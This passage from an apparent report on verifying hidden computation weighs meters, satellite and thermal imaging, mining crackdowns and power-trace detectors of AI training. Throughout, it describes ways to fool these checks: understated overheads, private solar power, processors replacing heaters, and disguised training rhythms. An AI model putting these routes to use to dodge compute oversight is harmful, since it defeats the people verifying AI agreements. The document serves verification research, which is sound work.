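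A register can miss analogue processors for a different reason. They calculate with continuously varying voltages or currents instead of separate arithmetic steps, so a rule that defines a processor by operations per second may not apply to them. Older factories can make many such circuits. The verifier would need to define registrable devices by what they can do, but nobody knows how to test whether an unfamiliar device can run a mind.

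Computing with living tissue would require almost nothing from chip factories. Laboratories already grow neurons on grids of electrodes and train them to do simple tasks. A mind made this way would not strictly be digital, but a community that wanted to evade the welfare floor might try it for that reason.

| Hardware | Inputs to count | Other uses of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Advanced lithography machines, masks, wafers, high-speed memory | Phones, servers |
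| Older or analogue chips | Older lithography machines, masks, wafers | Cars, appliances, most other electronics |
| Living neurons | Cell lines, nutrient fluid, incubators, electrode grids | Medicine, biological research |

The further a community moves down this table, the more innocent activity the verifier has to monitor. Inspectors could plausibly track every advanced lithography machine in the world. To track every incubator, they would have to visit hospitals, fertility clinics and university laboratories, and then work out which dishes of cells were computing anything.

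## What can electricity and heat measurements reveal?

An unregistered processor still uses energy and gives off heat, whatever it is made of, so a verifier can look for both without knowing what kind of machine to expect. At a site with known walls and cables, meters can account for the energy to within a few per cent or better. Finding an unknown site in a territory is much harder, as governments searching for illegal cryptocurrency miners have learned.

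### Two meters for one quantity

Nearly all of a site's electricity leaves as heat, so a meter on the supply cable and a meter on the cooling system measure almost the same quantity by unrelated methods. A community falsifying the energy account would have to tamper with both meters so that their readings still matched.

Large sites usually carry their heat away in water. The heat removed each second is

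*heat* = *flow* × *heat capacity* × *temperature rise*

Flow is the mass of water passing each second, heat capacity is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree (4,186 joules), and the temperature rise is the difference between the water coming back from the computers and the water going in. If the example site ran at its full 100 MW and warmed its water by 10 °C, it would have to pump about 2.4 tonnes of water a second:

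2,389 kg per second × 4,186 joules × 10 °C = 100 million watts.

The amount of heat a meter records depends on where the verifier puts it. Many sites cool their water with chillers, which work like refrigerators and push heat out of the building. The electricity that drives a chiller also becomes heat, but a meter on the indoor pipes doesn't measure that heat because it joins the flow outdoors. To account for it, the verifier can subtract the chillers' electricity from the supply or measure the heat further out. Some heat also leaks through the walls or leaves with the ventilation air.

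Electricity is easier to measure than heat. Utility billing meters for large customers are typically accurate to 0.2 or 0.5 per cent. Heat meters are typically accurate only to 2 to 5 per cent, because they combine the errors of a flow meter and two thermometers. With a temperature rise of 10 °C, an error of 0.1 °C in the measured difference causes a 1 per cent error in the heat measurement, which is 1 MW at the example site.

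Even the better meter's error of 0.5 per cent amounts to 0.5 MW on a 100 MW load, enough to run about 700 processors at 700 watts each, or 25,000 minds if each ran on a brain's 20 watts. The equipment would be easy to overlook because it takes up so little space. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 processors, occupies about half a square metre of floor and draws over 100 kilowatts (kW, or thousand watts), so four or five racks would use the whole 0.5 MW.

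The heat meter has a larger error but is still useful, because it can reveal hidden machines that draw power from an unmetered cable but share the site's cooling. If the two meters have standard errors of 0.5 MW and 2 MW, the difference between their readings has a standard error of 2.06 MW. Under the plutonium plant's rule of 3.29 standard errors, the smallest excess inspectors could reliably detect is 6.8 MW, or nearly 9,700 processors. To find anything smaller, they would do better to trace the cables by hand.

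### Overheads as a hiding place

The share of a site's electricity that goes to cooling and power-conversion losses depends on the site's design. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. If we count only the example site's 70 MW of processors as computing equipment, its PUE at full load is 100 ÷ 70 = 1.43.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to how the organisation estimates the size of AI data centres, cites a national report on data centre energy use that put the American average at 1.43 in 2023, but at only 1.14 for specialised AI sites. The guide also gives an average of 1.09 for Google's data centres in 2025.

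Suppose the community declares a ratio of 1.43 but has installed cooling good enough for 1.14. Its computers could then draw 87.7 MW of its 100 MW supply, instead of the declared 70 MW. The extra 17.7 MW would run about 25,000 hidden processors, 35 times as many as the supply meter's error allows, and the supply and heat readings would both match the declaration exactly.

The verifier can avoid this by metering the computers and the cooling equipment separately instead of accepting a ratio. Anyone hiding computers would then have to run them on the cooling circuits, and inspectors can compare the power those circuits draw with the rated power of the pumps and fans. An annual average would not be enough, because cooling takes less power on cold days and a community could use the difference to run extra computers.

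Servers also need power for ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, so Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 1.74 for many AI servers. On that basis, the 0.5 MW error is enough power for about 410 chips of 700 watts each, rather than about 700 chips. A verifier should still plan for about 700, since somebody running a few small programs may not need most of the other equipment.

### Estimating a site from above

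Without access to the meters, an outsider can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, which usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI does this with satellite images. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans, then use manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They apply two formulas:

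*computing power* = *capacity per unit* × *number of units* ÷ *cooling overhead*

*site power* = *computing power* × *peak PUE*

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI assumes a peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these figures. A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, every three gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat, which gives a capacity of 211.7 MW. The rule of thumb is the cooling-loop formula with the temperature difference fixed at about 5.6 °C.

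Some estimates are less accurate. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's results with another figure, they were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. This range slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same comparisons. A separate analysis suggests that 80 per cent of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW, and the extra 40 MW at the upper end would power 57,000 processors.

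Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much. A standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

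Combining several kinds of evidence helps in estimating a data center's power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, based on sources such as reported power figures, cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Satellite estimates of cooling capacity can expose a large false claim. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that when Musk announced that xAI's data centre had reached a gigawatt, Epoch AI found only about 350 MW of cooling in satellite images. Musk overstated his computing power, however, whereas a community hiding computation would understate it and could install less conspicuous cooling.

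A site's cooling equipment shows how much power the site could use, and infrared images can help show whether equipment is running. In Memphis, xAI had installed 35 gas turbines to generate its own electricity. Local officials claimed that only 15 were operating, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), which opposed the project. In April 2025 the centre commissioned a flight with a thermal camera, and the images indicated that 33 of the 35 were giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*. Thermal drone footage later showed turbines running at a second xAI power plant, in Southaven, Mississippi. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* dates the footage to January 2026.

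Even a count of turbines standing in the open can be uncertain. When campaigners sued over the Southaven plant in April 2026, they believed it had 33. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Turbines that arrived between the counts may explain some of the difference.

Thermal cameras can also detect turbines easily because their exhaust is very hot. A data centre's waste heat is only lukewarm, and satellites measure it together with everything else that warms the ground. One satellite study reported that the land surface at data centres warmed by about 2 °C on average when they opened, but Masley disputes this result. Replacing a field with roofs and car parks also warms the surface, whether or not the computers are running.

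### Searching a whole territory

Hidden sites are harder to study because analysts do not know where to look. Epoch AI starts from company announcements, news reports and permits, and uses satellite images mainly to confirm what it finds there. It estimates that in December 2026 its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. It concentrates on large sites and has not tried to list them all, but the companies that built these sites were mostly not trying to hide them.

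Researchers disagree about how far remote sensing can go. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, and also suggests looking for unusual electricity use, through grid data obtained by espionage or through devices that measure activity on the grid. Baker and colleagues rank satellite images among the less robust supplements to their main methods. The most detailed assessment comes from Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, who ask at what size each method stops working:

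| Site | AI chips (H100-equivalents) | What is visible outside | What else looks like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 known data centres, some factories and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 kW | 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Millions of commercial customers in the United States alone |

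Koopmanschap and Barten base their limit for satellites mainly on one experiment. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that these limits apply only to undisguised sites. If the owner is hiding the site, they think that even 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out. The smallest site in the table could run about 100 minds at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each, and a camera would show only a container with air conditioning.

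Sunlight makes it hopeless for a verifier to balance the heat of the whole territory instead of looking for individual buildings. Averaged over day and night, the sun delivers very roughly 200 watts to each square metre of ground, so a community of 100 square kilometres receives about 20,000 MW. An error of 0.5 per cent in measuring that would be 100 MW, as much as the whole example site.

Water can also hide heat. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that the heat from a hypothetical seabed data centre with 100,000 AI chips would probably be lost among natural variations in sea temperature in most open coastal water. Satellites have tracked a warm plume for up to 100 km from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant is far larger and releases its warm water at the surface. Teague and colleagues still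 think the seabed is a poor hiding place, because large AI training runs need constant repairs by hand and the ships and shipyards needed to build such a site are few and easy to watch. They consider a disguised industrial building on land an easier option.

An electrical balance is more practical, because wires confine electricity and utilities already meter it. The verifier would compare what power stations put into the grid with what customers' meters record. Cables and transformers always lose some electricity as heat. If a community uses 1,000 MW on average and its engineers can calculate these losses to within 0.5 per cent of total use, the uncertainty is 5 MW, enough to run about 7,000 processors.

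Smaller balance areas reduce that figure a great deal. Suppose a local transformer supplies 100 homes that use 1 kW each on average. An error of 0.5 per cent on the transformer's 100 kW is 500 watts, less than one processor draws. In the plutonium plant, dividing the account did not make a slow loss easier to detect, but a hidden computer takes all its power through one transformer, so its whole effect shows up in one small account. (The homes' own meters add errors of their own, so the real figure would be somewhat worse.)

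A transformer account can reveal only electricity that bypasses the customer's meter. If the owner of a hidden processor pays for its power, the transformer and the home meter both record it, and the account balances. The processor uses about 17 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly what an electric car uses to drive 90 km, so the verifier would have to ask every household with a high bill how it used the electricity.

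In a home with electric heating, even a high electricity bill doesn't show whether someone is running processors. A 700-watt processor gives off as much heat as a 700-watt heater, so replacing the heater with the processor changes neither the bill nor the infrared image of the house. If 10,000 homes each use 2 kW of electric heating on a winter night, 28,000 processors could replace that heating.

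Private generation keeps a computer's electricity use out of the grid's records entirely. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it a fairly easy way to defeat power monitoring at any scale, and add that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power may make it normal. Private generation at Memphis and Southaven took dozens of turbines, which campaigners noticed, but one mind needs much less power. If solar panels turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, they supply about 40 watts per square metre on average, so 18 square metres of panels and a good battery would keep one processor running. Inspectors could count the panels from the air, but they could not tell what the electricity was for.

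### The search for illegal Bitcoin miners

Governments have already tried to find undeclared computers by their power use. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that make vast numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the network pays whoever finds a solution. Mining is profitable where electricity is cheap, so many miners steal electricity. They have to keep computers that use a lot of power running unnoticed for months, as would a community hiding digital minds.

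China acted against Bitcoin mining in June 2021 and banned it outright in September. Cambridge researchers who map the industry recorded China's share of the world's mining as zero in July and August. Forkast reported that mining in China was back at 30.47 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second in September. By January 2022, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, China had 21.11 per cent of the world total, second only to the United States.

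So many machines probably did not stop for two months and then restart just as the ban became complete. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* gives the simpler explanation that miners hid their locations behind foreign proxy servers until they thought it was safe to stop hiding. The Cambridge map relied on the internet addresses from which miners connected to mining pools (groups that share earnings), not on electricity measurements.

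If the machines used 50 joules per trillion hashes, which was typical of equipment at the time, 30.47 exahashes per second would take about 1,500 MW, the full supply of 15 example sites. Chinese authorities had far better access to the grid than any foreign inspector would. They may have failed to find these miners or chosen to leave them alone, and the Cambridge data don't show which. A verifier that relied on local officials to report unusual power use would face the same ambiguity.

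Malaysia has searched for crypto miners mainly because they steal electricity. A deputy minister told parliament that authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That is about 25 machines a raid, so most of the sites were far too small to find by satellite. The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) also reports 629 arrests. The energy ministry linked about $1.1 billion in losses over five years to some 14,000 illegal sites.

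The Malaysian authorities use several of the methods described above. Free Malaysia Today's *5,133 kes curi elektrik sejak 2021, kerugian cecah RM41 juta* (2026) reports that they had installed 5.56 million smart meters in Peninsular Malaysia by 2025, and that they also use drones and handheld thermal devices. A member of parliament asked how many thefts the transformer meters and smart meters had exposed, and how much the national utility had lost. The reported figures were 5,133 cases since 2021 and 41 million ringgit in losses. If these cover only thefts found by the meters, the meters exposed a small part of the losses from mining, and most of the rest must have been found in other ways.

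The raids have not ended the thefts. Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026) reports that in May 2026 another deputy minister put the cost of electricity theft for mining at 700 million ringgit a year. At an assumed price of half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the stolen electricity averages 160 MW, enough for nearly 230,000 of the example site's processors. COINTURK's *Malezya 2022’den mayıs 2026’ya kadar 75 binden fazla kripto madencilik cihazına* reports that the government set up a committee that includes the finance ministry, the central bank and the utility after the ministry published its five-year loss figures in 2025.

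Iran licenses cryptocurrency miners, but when President Hassan Rouhani suspended all mining in May 2021 because of power cuts, he said that about 85 per cent of it was unlicensed. The authorities have since offered rewards to people who report illegal mines, which suggests that they did not expect to find them all with meters.

Hidden minds would be harder to find than Bitcoin miners, because a mind can run without contacting anybody and there is no public total of how many are running. A miner has to contact the Bitcoin network to get paid, and that contact allowed the Cambridge researchers to notice mining in China again. Anyone can also estimate how much mining is going on worldwide from the speed at which the network's puzzles are solved, even without knowing where the machines are.

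However, Malaysia's miners had a strong reason to keep going, since a mine can pay for itself before anyone raids it. Someone who gained little from running a hidden mind might be easier to deter. Malaysia was also looking for a crime that costs its utility money, and it had no inspectors inside people's homes. A verifier with the right to enter buildings could follow up many more suspicious readings.

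The miners were detectable mainly because they stole electricity. On the day the deputy minister gave his estimate, officials inspected two houses in Kuantan where they suspected miners of stealing about 34,000 ringgit of electricity a month. At half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the two houses were drawing about 93 kW, enough for 130 processors. If the tenants had paid for that electricity, comparing the transformer's meter with the houses' meters would have shown no discrepancy.

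## How much computation can a power reading leave unexplained?

With an accurate meter on every cable, the verifier knows how much energy a community's computers used but still has to work out how much computing they did. Dividing the total by a fixed energy per operation is unreliable, because the energy per operation can vary about 25-fold on a single chip, and whoever runs the chip controls most of the causes of that variation.

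### Why a joule does not buy a fixed number of operations

A processor calculates by switching tiny circuits between 0 and 1, and each switch takes a little energy. The energy of one operation is roughly

*energy per operation* = *share of circuits that switch* × *capacitance per operation* × *voltage*<sup>2</sup>

Capacitance measures how much charge the circuits take up. It depends on the number format, because multiplying two 32-bit numbers involves far more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. It also depends on where numbers are stored, because fetching one from a distant part of the chip involves more wiring than fetching one from nearby. The share of circuits that switch depends on the data. A circuit that receives the same digit twice in a row doesn't switch, so processing repetitive data takes less energy than processing varied data.

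Clock speed does not appear in the formula, because doubling it doubles both the power and the number of operations per second. It still matters indirectly, because chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster. The energy per operation is about 1.5 times as high at 10 per cent above normal voltage as at 10 per cent below it.

Kimpson and colleagues measured most of these effects on an Nvidia A100 chip. They had it multiply large tables of numbers in every combination of five number formats, two memory arrangements and six kinds of data. The format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, the data by a factor of 1.88 and the memory arrangement by only 4 per cent. The memory effect was small because this kind of multiplication does many operations on each number it fetches. The effect would probably be much larger for other programs. The researchers could not control the voltage,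 so they used the factor of 1.5 from chip physics for its effect.

The most efficient combination used 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and the least efficient used 19.5. One joule was therefore enough for between 51 billion and 1.3 trillion operations, depending on the combination.

### Two ways to use sensors

The work account described earlier assumes that declared programs ran about as efficiently as they could. Baker and colleagues propose two alternatives that depend more on sensors.

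In one of them, the verifier estimates the number of operations from the power:

*operations* = *energy used* × *operations per joule*

Both quantities change over time, so the verifier would do this for each short interval and add up the results. A processor at the example site performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 700 watts, or 0.7 picojoules per operation. If the site's processors drew 28 MW on average over a day, they would have done 40,000 processor-days of work. But if they needed half as much energy per operation as the verifier believed, they would have done 80,000 processor-days of work.

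Baker and colleagues suggest narrowing the range with other measurements, such as the chips' temperature, the available cooling and perhaps magnetic fields. They think the remaining error might be small for any one workload. However, the verifier may not know which workload is running, and the same readings might fit one number of operations if the chip was training an AI model and another if it was running a finished one. The weather also has some effect. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the amount of work its chips did varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

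The verifier then has to compare the estimate with the declared work, which is complicated by repeated calculations. During training, a chip often calculates an intermediate result twice because that is quicker than storing it and fetching it again. The power meter registers both calculations, while a count of the operations the program needs includes only one. The verifier can allow for this:

*operations accounted for* = *declared operations* × *allowed repetition*

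Suppose the declared program needs 30,000 processor-days of operations and the verifier accepts a repetition factor of 1.2. The declaration then accounts for 36,000 of the 40,000 processor-days, leaving 4,000 unexplained. A factor of 1 would be safer, but an honest community would then have to give up repeating calculations, which is a useful shortcut. This is mostly not a problem for inference (running a finished model), which does not normally repeat calculations.

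The other proposal matches physical patterns instead of converting joules into operations. The verifier models the declared workload, or runs it on similar machines under its own control, to learn what pattern it should produce, such as the rise and fall of power over time or the rate at which data move in and out. The verifier then counts the hours in which the site's chips showed that pattern and treats those hours as accounted for. Baker and colleagues leave open whether somebody could produce the expected pattern in fewer hours than the declared work should take, and they recommend testing this.

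Both methods work better with meters close to the chips. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre, but the verifier then has to subtract the power used by everything other than AI chips. Measuring each chip separately avoids the error this subtraction introduces, though it may require redesigned servers with a sensor between each chip and its power supply.

### From a reading to an upper limit

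Kimpson and colleagues asked what is the largest amount of hidden computing that a power reading cannot rule out. They start from a simple model of the power a machine draws:

*P* = *rF* + *P*<sub>0</sub>

*P* is the power in watts, *F* is the number of operations per second and *r* is the energy per operation. *P*<sub>0</sub> is the overhead, the power the machine draws without doing any operations, for example through leakage in its circuits. The meter measures only *P*. A machine doing a few operations that each use a lot of energy can draw as much power as one doing many operations that each use little, so the verifier cannot calculate *F* from *P* alone.

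The verifier can, however, measure how far each unknown could vary. The calculation needs a range for the energy of a declared operation, a range for the overhead, and the least energy that a hidden operation could take. It uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *r*<sub>lo</sub>, *r*<sub>hi</sub> | Least and most energy that a declared operation could take |
| *r*<sub>cov</sub> | Least energy that a hidden operation could take |
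| Δ*E*<sub>0</sub> | Difference between the most and the least energy the overhead could have used in the period |
| *C*<sub>max</sub> | Operations the machine could do in the period at full speed, in the declared number format |
| *h* | Declared operations as a share of *C*<sub>max</sub> |
| γ | Top speed in the hidden work's number format, divided by top speed in the declared format |
| β | Largest amount of hidden work the verifier cannot rule out, as a share of *C*<sub>max</sub> |

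Kimpson and colleagues assume a perfect meter that nobody can tamper with. They also assume that the declared operations took place, which a power meter can't confirm.

The verifier cannot raise an alarm if an honest machine might have used as much energy as the meter shows. It therefore has to accept any total up to the highest honest one, in which every declared operation took *r*<sub>hi</sub> and the overhead was at its maximum. If the declared work in fact took *r*<sub>lo</sub> per operation and the overhead was at its minimum, some energy is left over for hidden work:

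*spare energy* = (*r*<sub>hi</sub> − *r*<sub>lo</sub>) × *h* × *C*<sub>max</sub> + Δ*E*<sub>0</sub>

Dividing this by the energy of a hidden operation gives the number of hidden operations it could pay for. Dividing again by *C*<sub>max</sub> turns that number into a share of the machine's capacity:

*energy limit* = *h*(*r*<sub>hi</sub> − *r*<sub>lo</sub>)/*r*<sub>cov</sub> + Δ*E*<sub>0</sub>/(*r*<sub>cov</sub> · *C*<sub>max</sub>)

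The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Declared work at full speed takes up a share *h* of the period, so

*capacity limit* = γ(1 − *h*)

Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is whichever is smaller.

One processor from the example site could do 10<sup>15</sup> operations during a one-second reading. Suppose, with invented figures, that declared operations take 0.4 to 0.6 picojoules each, hidden ones take at least 0.5, and the overhead is between 50 and 100 watts. Hidden work uses the declared format, so γ is 1. The community declares 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations, so *h* is 0.5.

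A processor doing only the declared work could have used up to 300 joules on that work and 100 on overhead, so the verifier must accept any reading up to 400 joules. If the processor really used 200 joules on the declared work and 50 on overhead, 150 joules are left for hidden operations. At 0.5 picojoules per operation, that is enough for 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations, or 0.3 of the processor's capacity. This is below the capacity limit of 0.5, so β is 0.3.

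If the community declares more work, the energy limit rises because there is more work whose energy use the verifier is unsure of. The capacity limit falls because there is less free time. At *h* = 0.9 the energy limit is 0.46 but the capacity limit is only 0.1, so β is 0.1. In this example β is highest, at about 0.36, when the declared work fills 64 per cent of the capacity. The community chooses how much work to declare, so Kimpson and colleagues quote the highest value of β over all *h*.

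### What the A100 measurements gave

For their main result, Kimpson and colleagues assume the verifier has confirmed that the declared work ran in a 16-bit format. This removes the largest source of uncertainty and leaves a range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per declared operation. They also measured the overhead in five idle states, from a cold card to one that had just finished heavy work. After allowing for meter error, the range was 41.2 watts wide.

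To find the cost of hidden operations, they ran a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second window and added increasing amounts of other work. The energy rose in a straight line, and its slope gave a minimum of 0.51 picojoules per 8-bit operation. An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and twice as many in the 8-bit format, so γ is 2. The two limits are then

*energy limit* = 2.14*h* + 0.26

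*capacity limit* = 2(1 − *h*)

They meet at *h* = 0.42, where β is 1.16. In the worst case, the power reading is consistent with more hidden operations than the machine could do at full speed in its declared format. If the figures carried over to the example site's hardware, its 100,000 processors could do up to 116,000 processors' worth of hidden work, because that work could use the faster format.

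A real cheat might not be able to hide that much, because the calculation assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all take the least possible energy at once, which may be impossible for any single program. So Kimpson and colleagues also tried to hide work in practice. They matched the energy of an honest run and a cheating run, and cheating runs that hid work equal to as much as 0.41 of the chip's capacity passed the meter's check. The true worst case for this chip is therefore at least 0.41, or 41,000 processors' worth at the example site.

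The power reading still rules out about a quarter of the hidden operations that the earlier work account allowed. That account left room for 92,000 processor-days' worth in a format twice as fast. By the A100 formula, each of the 24,000 processor-days of declared work leaves spare energy for 2.14 processor-days of hidden operations, and the overhead of each of the 70,000 powered processors leaves enough for another 0.26. These add up to about 69,000 processor-days' worth. This calculation treats the whole site as one large machine. Kimpson and colleagues don't offer a formula for many processors, because the result depends on how the operator divides the work among them.

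### Which extra measurements help

The limit falls if the verifier learns more about the declared work or can justify assumptions about the hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues added these one at a time, keeping all the earlier ones:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Processors' worth at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 116,000 |
| Voltage, memory use, and the energy the declared work takes when run again | 0.34 | 34,000 |
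| Hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as the AI programs they measured | 0.071 | 7,100 |
| The processors were never cold during the period | 0.059 | 5,900 |

Rerunning the declared work on the verifier's own hardware and measuring its energy lowers β from 1.16 to 0.34. The verifier's chips will not match the community's exactly. Measurements on four A100s agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent, and Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. If the chips came from different makers and the difference was 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54.

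Rerunning the work also helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the community ran it, and can infer the voltage from that. Otherwise, β stays at about 1. Nobody can yet read the clock speed reliably when the operator may be cheating. The chip could report its own clock speed, the site could lock it, or an antenna beside the rack might pick it up from the chip's radio emissions, but none of these methods is ready for use.

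The next reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, assumes that every hidden operation uses at least 2.53 picojoules. Kimpson and colleagues measured that minimum on part of a real language model processing real text, because the earlier minimum of 0.51 picojoules came from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. Under this assumption, a spare joule supports only a fifth as many operations. The researchers don't claim that every useful program uses that much energy per operation.

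That assumption is reasonable for an agreement about large language models but has little support for digital minds, since nobody knows what kind of program a mind would be. The verifier could still assume that a busy processor isn't cold. Combined with rerunning the declared work at a known clock speed, that assumption gives a β of 0.28, or 28,000 processors' worth. Kimpson and colleagues also calculate lower limits for hidden work in a 16-bit format, because they think anyone secretly training a frontier model would need such a format. This is risky to assume about minds, since Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits may be enough for the brain's synapses.

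If each mind needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, 28,000 processors could run 28,000 minds. Even the tightest result in the table, 5,900 processors, is nearly twice the 3,000 chips used earlier as an example of what an AI agreement might need to detect. Most of that remainder comes from uncertainty about overhead. If the verifier had a trusted way to measure overhead directly, β would fall to about 0.03, equivalent to 3,000 processors.

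All these figures come from one model of chip, and the energy readings came from the chip's own sensor because the researchers didn't have a separate meter. An outside meter would also measure cooling and power-conversion losses, which would widen the range for overhead. The figure of 1.16 might be too low, because a cheating operator could vary the voltage, which the experiments never did.

### Patterns in power over time

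Two programs that use the same total energy in an hour may draw power in very different patterns, which frequent meter readings can distinguish. Three studies from late 2026 tested how much these patterns reveal about AI workloads.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples of normal work, including 17 language models, each run and trained in three different ways, and 25 non-AI workloads. A program that had learned from some of the models correctly classified 97 per cent of recordings of others as training, inference or non-AI work.

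Training was distinguishable mainly by a short dip in power when the chip updated the model after each round of learning. The dip occurs because the update depends more on memory speed than on calculation. Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. Their detector still caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises, even without earlier examples of the disguise being tested. It caught only 48 to 88 per cent of cases for the fourth, depending on the model, but adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent.

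That method needs a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter for a whole site could be enough. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate at once, then pause to exchange results. Power drops by around 30 per cent during each pause, and the cycle repeats about once a second. The frequency drifts as chips slow down or warm up, so the researchers adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can track slow changes in frequency.

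The tracker was tested on simulated sites because no measurements from a real one were available. It analysed five minutes of data at a time and found at least 96 per cent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the samples that contained no large training run. A simpler test that searched for a fixed frequency found 98 per cent of runs with a steady rhythm but as few as 23 per cent when the rhythm drifted. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. An ordinary billing meter that records energy every half hour would miss the rhythm.

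The researchers also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Most had little effect on the tracker, but the best hid training in 73 per cent of the five-minute samples. Over a whole day, 87 per cent of those runs still set off an alarm, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. In a small test, training hidden this way needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. That is a serious handicap for a company racing to build a better model, though somebody with no deadline might accept it.

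A rhythm does not prove that anyone is training a model. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a large batch of inference can have a similar cycle, and that an A100's own power controller produces a slow oscillation. Some sites may install batteries to smooth their load for the grid. The batteries would flatten the rhythm, so the meter should sit between them and the processors.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried a method closer to Baker and colleagues' pattern-matching proposal. He trained a detector only on the declared work, and it raised an alarm at anything else. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU running a small language model. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling.

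The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways that were absent from the data used to build it. Kimpson also embedded short episodes of training in the declared work, and the detector caught all 188 that he scored, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, although the chip was active for only half an hour of that time. If that rate held at the example site, 100,000 probes would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so the verifier would need a much stricter rule for deciding which alarms to investigate.

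The method depends on good recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the detector raised an alarm almost continuously while the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. When he used idle recordings to set the alarm threshold but not to train the detector, it missed all 188 episodes of undeclared work and raised no false alarms, which made the mistake much harder to notice. Undeclared work that runs during the recording can also make the detector fail without an obvious sign. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording, and should sometimes run known undeclared work to check that the alarm goes off. It should also record on several days, because a detector trained on a short recording of text generation from one day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

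### Would a digital mind leave a pattern?

Nobody has recorded the power use of a digital mind, so we have to infer the answer from what these studies show about other programs. Detectors that look for training would be the least useful, because a mind might never be trained the way a language model is, or its training might have finished before the mistreatment began. A mind that worked like a present-day language model would probably look like ordinary inference.

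A detailed brain simulation might have its own rhythm. Sandberg and Bostrom's model of single neurons updates every connection 1,000 times a second. If the simulation ran on many processors, they would have to exchange signals regularly, perhaps after every update. At real-time speed, the rhythm could reach 1,000 cycles a second, far too fast for the simulated site meter, which took 20 readings a second. A probe on each chip could detect it. If the simulation ran a thousand times slower than real time, the rhythm would fall to about one cycle a second, which the site meter could detect but which might look like training.

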